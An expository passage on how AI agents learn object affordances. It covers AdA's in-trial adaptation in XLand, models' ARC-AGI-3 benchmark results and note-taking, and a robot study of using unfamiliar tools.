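Training with many goals can require an agent to tell objects apart. For example, Hill and colleagues gave their agents instructions that required them to distinguish a mug from a vase. The room-exploring agents of Das and colleagues had no need to make such distinctions.

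Object-based input can supply some of what an agent would otherwise have to learn, as the lists of boxes and ramps did in hide-and-seek. The object-based Atari agents coped much better with changed colours than with changed gameplay, so such input seems to help an agent handle superficial changes but not learn what the objects are for.

Designers can also build in affordances. Khetarpal and colleagues' affordance filter improved predictions for an unfamiliar push, but the task was small and the designers had already chosen which outcomes mattered.

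### Learning in the weights and learning during a trial

An agent with memory can keep learning after training has fixed its weights. Suppose that blue ladders hold the agent and red ones collapse in some worlds, and the reverse is true in others. The weights can't store which ladders will hold, because that changes from world to world, so during training the agent can only learn to try a ladder and remember what happened.

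An evaluator can separate the two kinds of learning by giving an agent several attempts in the same world. The success rates below are invented.

| Agent | First attempt | Fifth attempt | Fifth attempt, memory wiped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a fixed rule in training, tested where it holds | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Works out each world's rule as it goes | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Does neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

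A test with only one attempt would make the last two agents look the same, and reporting only the fifth attempt would hide the difference between the first two. If the first attempt lasts long enough for the agent to learn during it, the result reflects that learning as well as what the weights contain.

### New object rules within minutes

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA to learn during a trial. They extended XLand with rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent sees some rules in its input, while others are partly or completely hidden.

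A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it discovered in later trials. AdA had up to six trials per task in training and up to 13 in the tests. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Its first-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not lowered them.

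In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, which can make the goal impossible to reach. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes got stuck this way. With eight trials, it collected the right objects efficiently and scored nearly as well as a copy whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

AdA could have improved without learning the rules. Every trial of a task starts the same way except for the direction the agent faces, so an agent could remember where things are and repeat the route that worked. One test would be to move the objects between trials while keeping the rules the same. If AdA still immediately brought the right pair together, it would have learned something about the objects.

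On 30 hand-built tasks, AdA improved about as fast as people did, although the people reported lag in the controls. AdA failed some tasks that people solved, including one where it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Training on billions of tasks taught AdA to find out how objects combine, but that skill did not extend to this kind of tool use. The researchers note that situations requiring it are extremely rare in XLand.

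The Adaptive Agents Team also found that an agent with an ordinary recurrent memory couldn't adapt to these tasks. Adding attention, which let the agent look back at particular past moments, gave it most of the best design's performance. Longer memories helped too, mainly when the agent had several trials. Agents did much better when a program chose tasks at the edge of their ability than when it chose them at random.

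The researchers then compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion, and agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks. The larger pool had more physical layouts (50,000 instead of 4,000) and more games, meaning combinations of goals and rules (500,000 instead of 50,000). This is good evidence that variety helps, but because layouts and games increased together, we can't tell whether varied worlds or varied goals mattered more. Each comparison used only one random seed, because the researchers had seen little difference between seeds.

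### Agents that have read about ladders

An agent built on a language model has already been trained on text about ladders and keys before any reinforcement learning. If it fetches a key to open a door, the knowledge may come from that text, as it probably did for the hide-and-seek agents in *AgentGarten*. To test whether such an agent can learn about objects for itself, an evaluator needs objects that nobody has written about.

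*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzle games made for this purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, and the designers try to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the aim and the rules. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers do assume some basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, collide and fall.

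The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random gives a low score. Models scored below 1% in March 2026. The table gives later results from ARC Prize. The standard-setup scores for November's models are as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
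| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the other, so memory made most of the difference. The 99.9% score came from a different reasoning setting. A low score in the standard setup therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn the games. Similarly, AdA's results with a plain recurrent memory understated what its training could achieve.

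In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who completed the level, so the comparison is fairly demanding. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists models from three companies above 97%.

These scores don't show which training produced the ability. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a Gemini model used the correct colour numbering for the older ARC puzzles although the prompt hadn't given it, which suggests the model had trained on those puzzles. Developers could also train models on large numbers of invented games similar to the new ones. The resulting skill would be real, but it would be another effect of varied training rather than of reading alone.

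### Old games in new ones, and what the notes show

Knowledge from text can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models and found that they repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. In a game about combining key-like shapes, GPT-5.5 thought it was playing Breakout and wasted its actions testing whether the objects worked as they do in Breakout.

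In another game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook this for a game about sand. Opus 4.7 identified one action that turned the container and another that dipped it, but never combined them into a plan. It had learned what each action did, but not what the container was for. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

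Success on one level could also mislead an evaluator into thinking that a model understood the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It failed the second level, which depended on pushing objects and matching shapes, because it kept using a version of that theory.

GPT-6 Astra's notes were more accurate. In a game with extendable coloured parts, it recorded their current lengths, which control changed which part, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for fighting and for moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

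Unlike activations, written notes contain readable claims about objects, which the game's designers can mark right or wrong because they know the real rules. Notes can also show when the agent learned something. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so any game rules in those files must come from playing the game or from earlier knowledge. The best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

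Code is better evidence than prose because a program makes definite predictions that can fail. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) has the model write each game's rules as a program that predicts the next state, then correct the program whenever a prediction is wrong. The program is an explicit estimate of P, the next-state probabilities in the affordance formula, so we can read from it what each action makes possible. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. The budgets differed, so the comparison is only rough.

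A correct note doesn't prove that the model acts on it, especially when the setup preserves hidden reasoning, because the model may then rely on something it never wrote down. The evaluator could check by editing the notes, which is much easier than editing activations. For example, the evaluator can swap the recorded positions of the "rotate" and "extend" buttons and see whether the model clicks the wrong one. Notes about one game also don't show whether the model would recognise a similar object in another. The games have fixed rules and wait for each move, so success in them doesn't show how a model would handle a real ladder.

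### Robots with unfamiliar tools

An agent using real tools must also control them. *A2-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could do a familiar job with a tool it had never used. The jobs were moving a keyring from one peg to another, cutting through sand and putting the cut portion in a bowl, and lifting a plate from a rack to a higher level. People first demonstrated each job by remote control, using 5 to 12 different tools.

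GPT-6 Astra then rebuilt the demonstrations in a simulator and looked for the part of each tool that did the job, such as a hooked tip or a cutting edge. It tested each guess by simulating the job with another tool, moving the part it guessed for that tool along the demonstrated path. On its first guess for one hook, the hook missed the ring. On a later guess, the hook entered the ring but tilted forward, so the ring slid off. It succeeded when it chose a flat or slightly hollow part near the tip and kept that part level.

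The system gives the robot's policy 12 numbers for the position and direction of the tool's working part. For a new tool, it builds a simulated copy and repeats the tests before the robot moves. In simulation, it succeeded 86.1% of the time with new tools, compared with 37.8% when Astra named the working part without testing it. The real robot performed much worse.

| Method | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
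|---|---|---|
| Standard robot policy, π0.5 | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| Astra controlling the robot directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Working parts found without repeated simulation tests | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| Full system | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| Working parts marked by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

These results support building affordances into a policy. Telling the policy about the working part raised success with new tools from 4.7% to 22.0%, and testing the guesses in simulation raised it to 35.3%. The advantage over direct control by Astra is less certain. The full system succeeded in 53 of 150 attempts (95% Wilson interval 28% to 43%), and direct control succeeded in 15 of 60 (16% to 37%).

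Using a variety of demonstration tools improved transfer here too. After demonstrations with one tool for the keyring job, the system's success rate in simulation averaged 56.2% but ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the new tool. After demonstrations with five tools, the average was 81.3% and the range was 78.7% to 86.4%. With a single example, the system had apparently picked out features that suited only some of the other tools.

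The experiment provides little evidence about learning from reward, because the policy learned by imitating people, and a language model identified the working parts. But it helps separate knowing a tool from handling it. Even when people marked the working parts, the robot failed with new tools more than half the time, so many of its failures must come from poor control. The full system did 12 percentage points worse, which is roughly the effect of its mistakes about the tools themselves.
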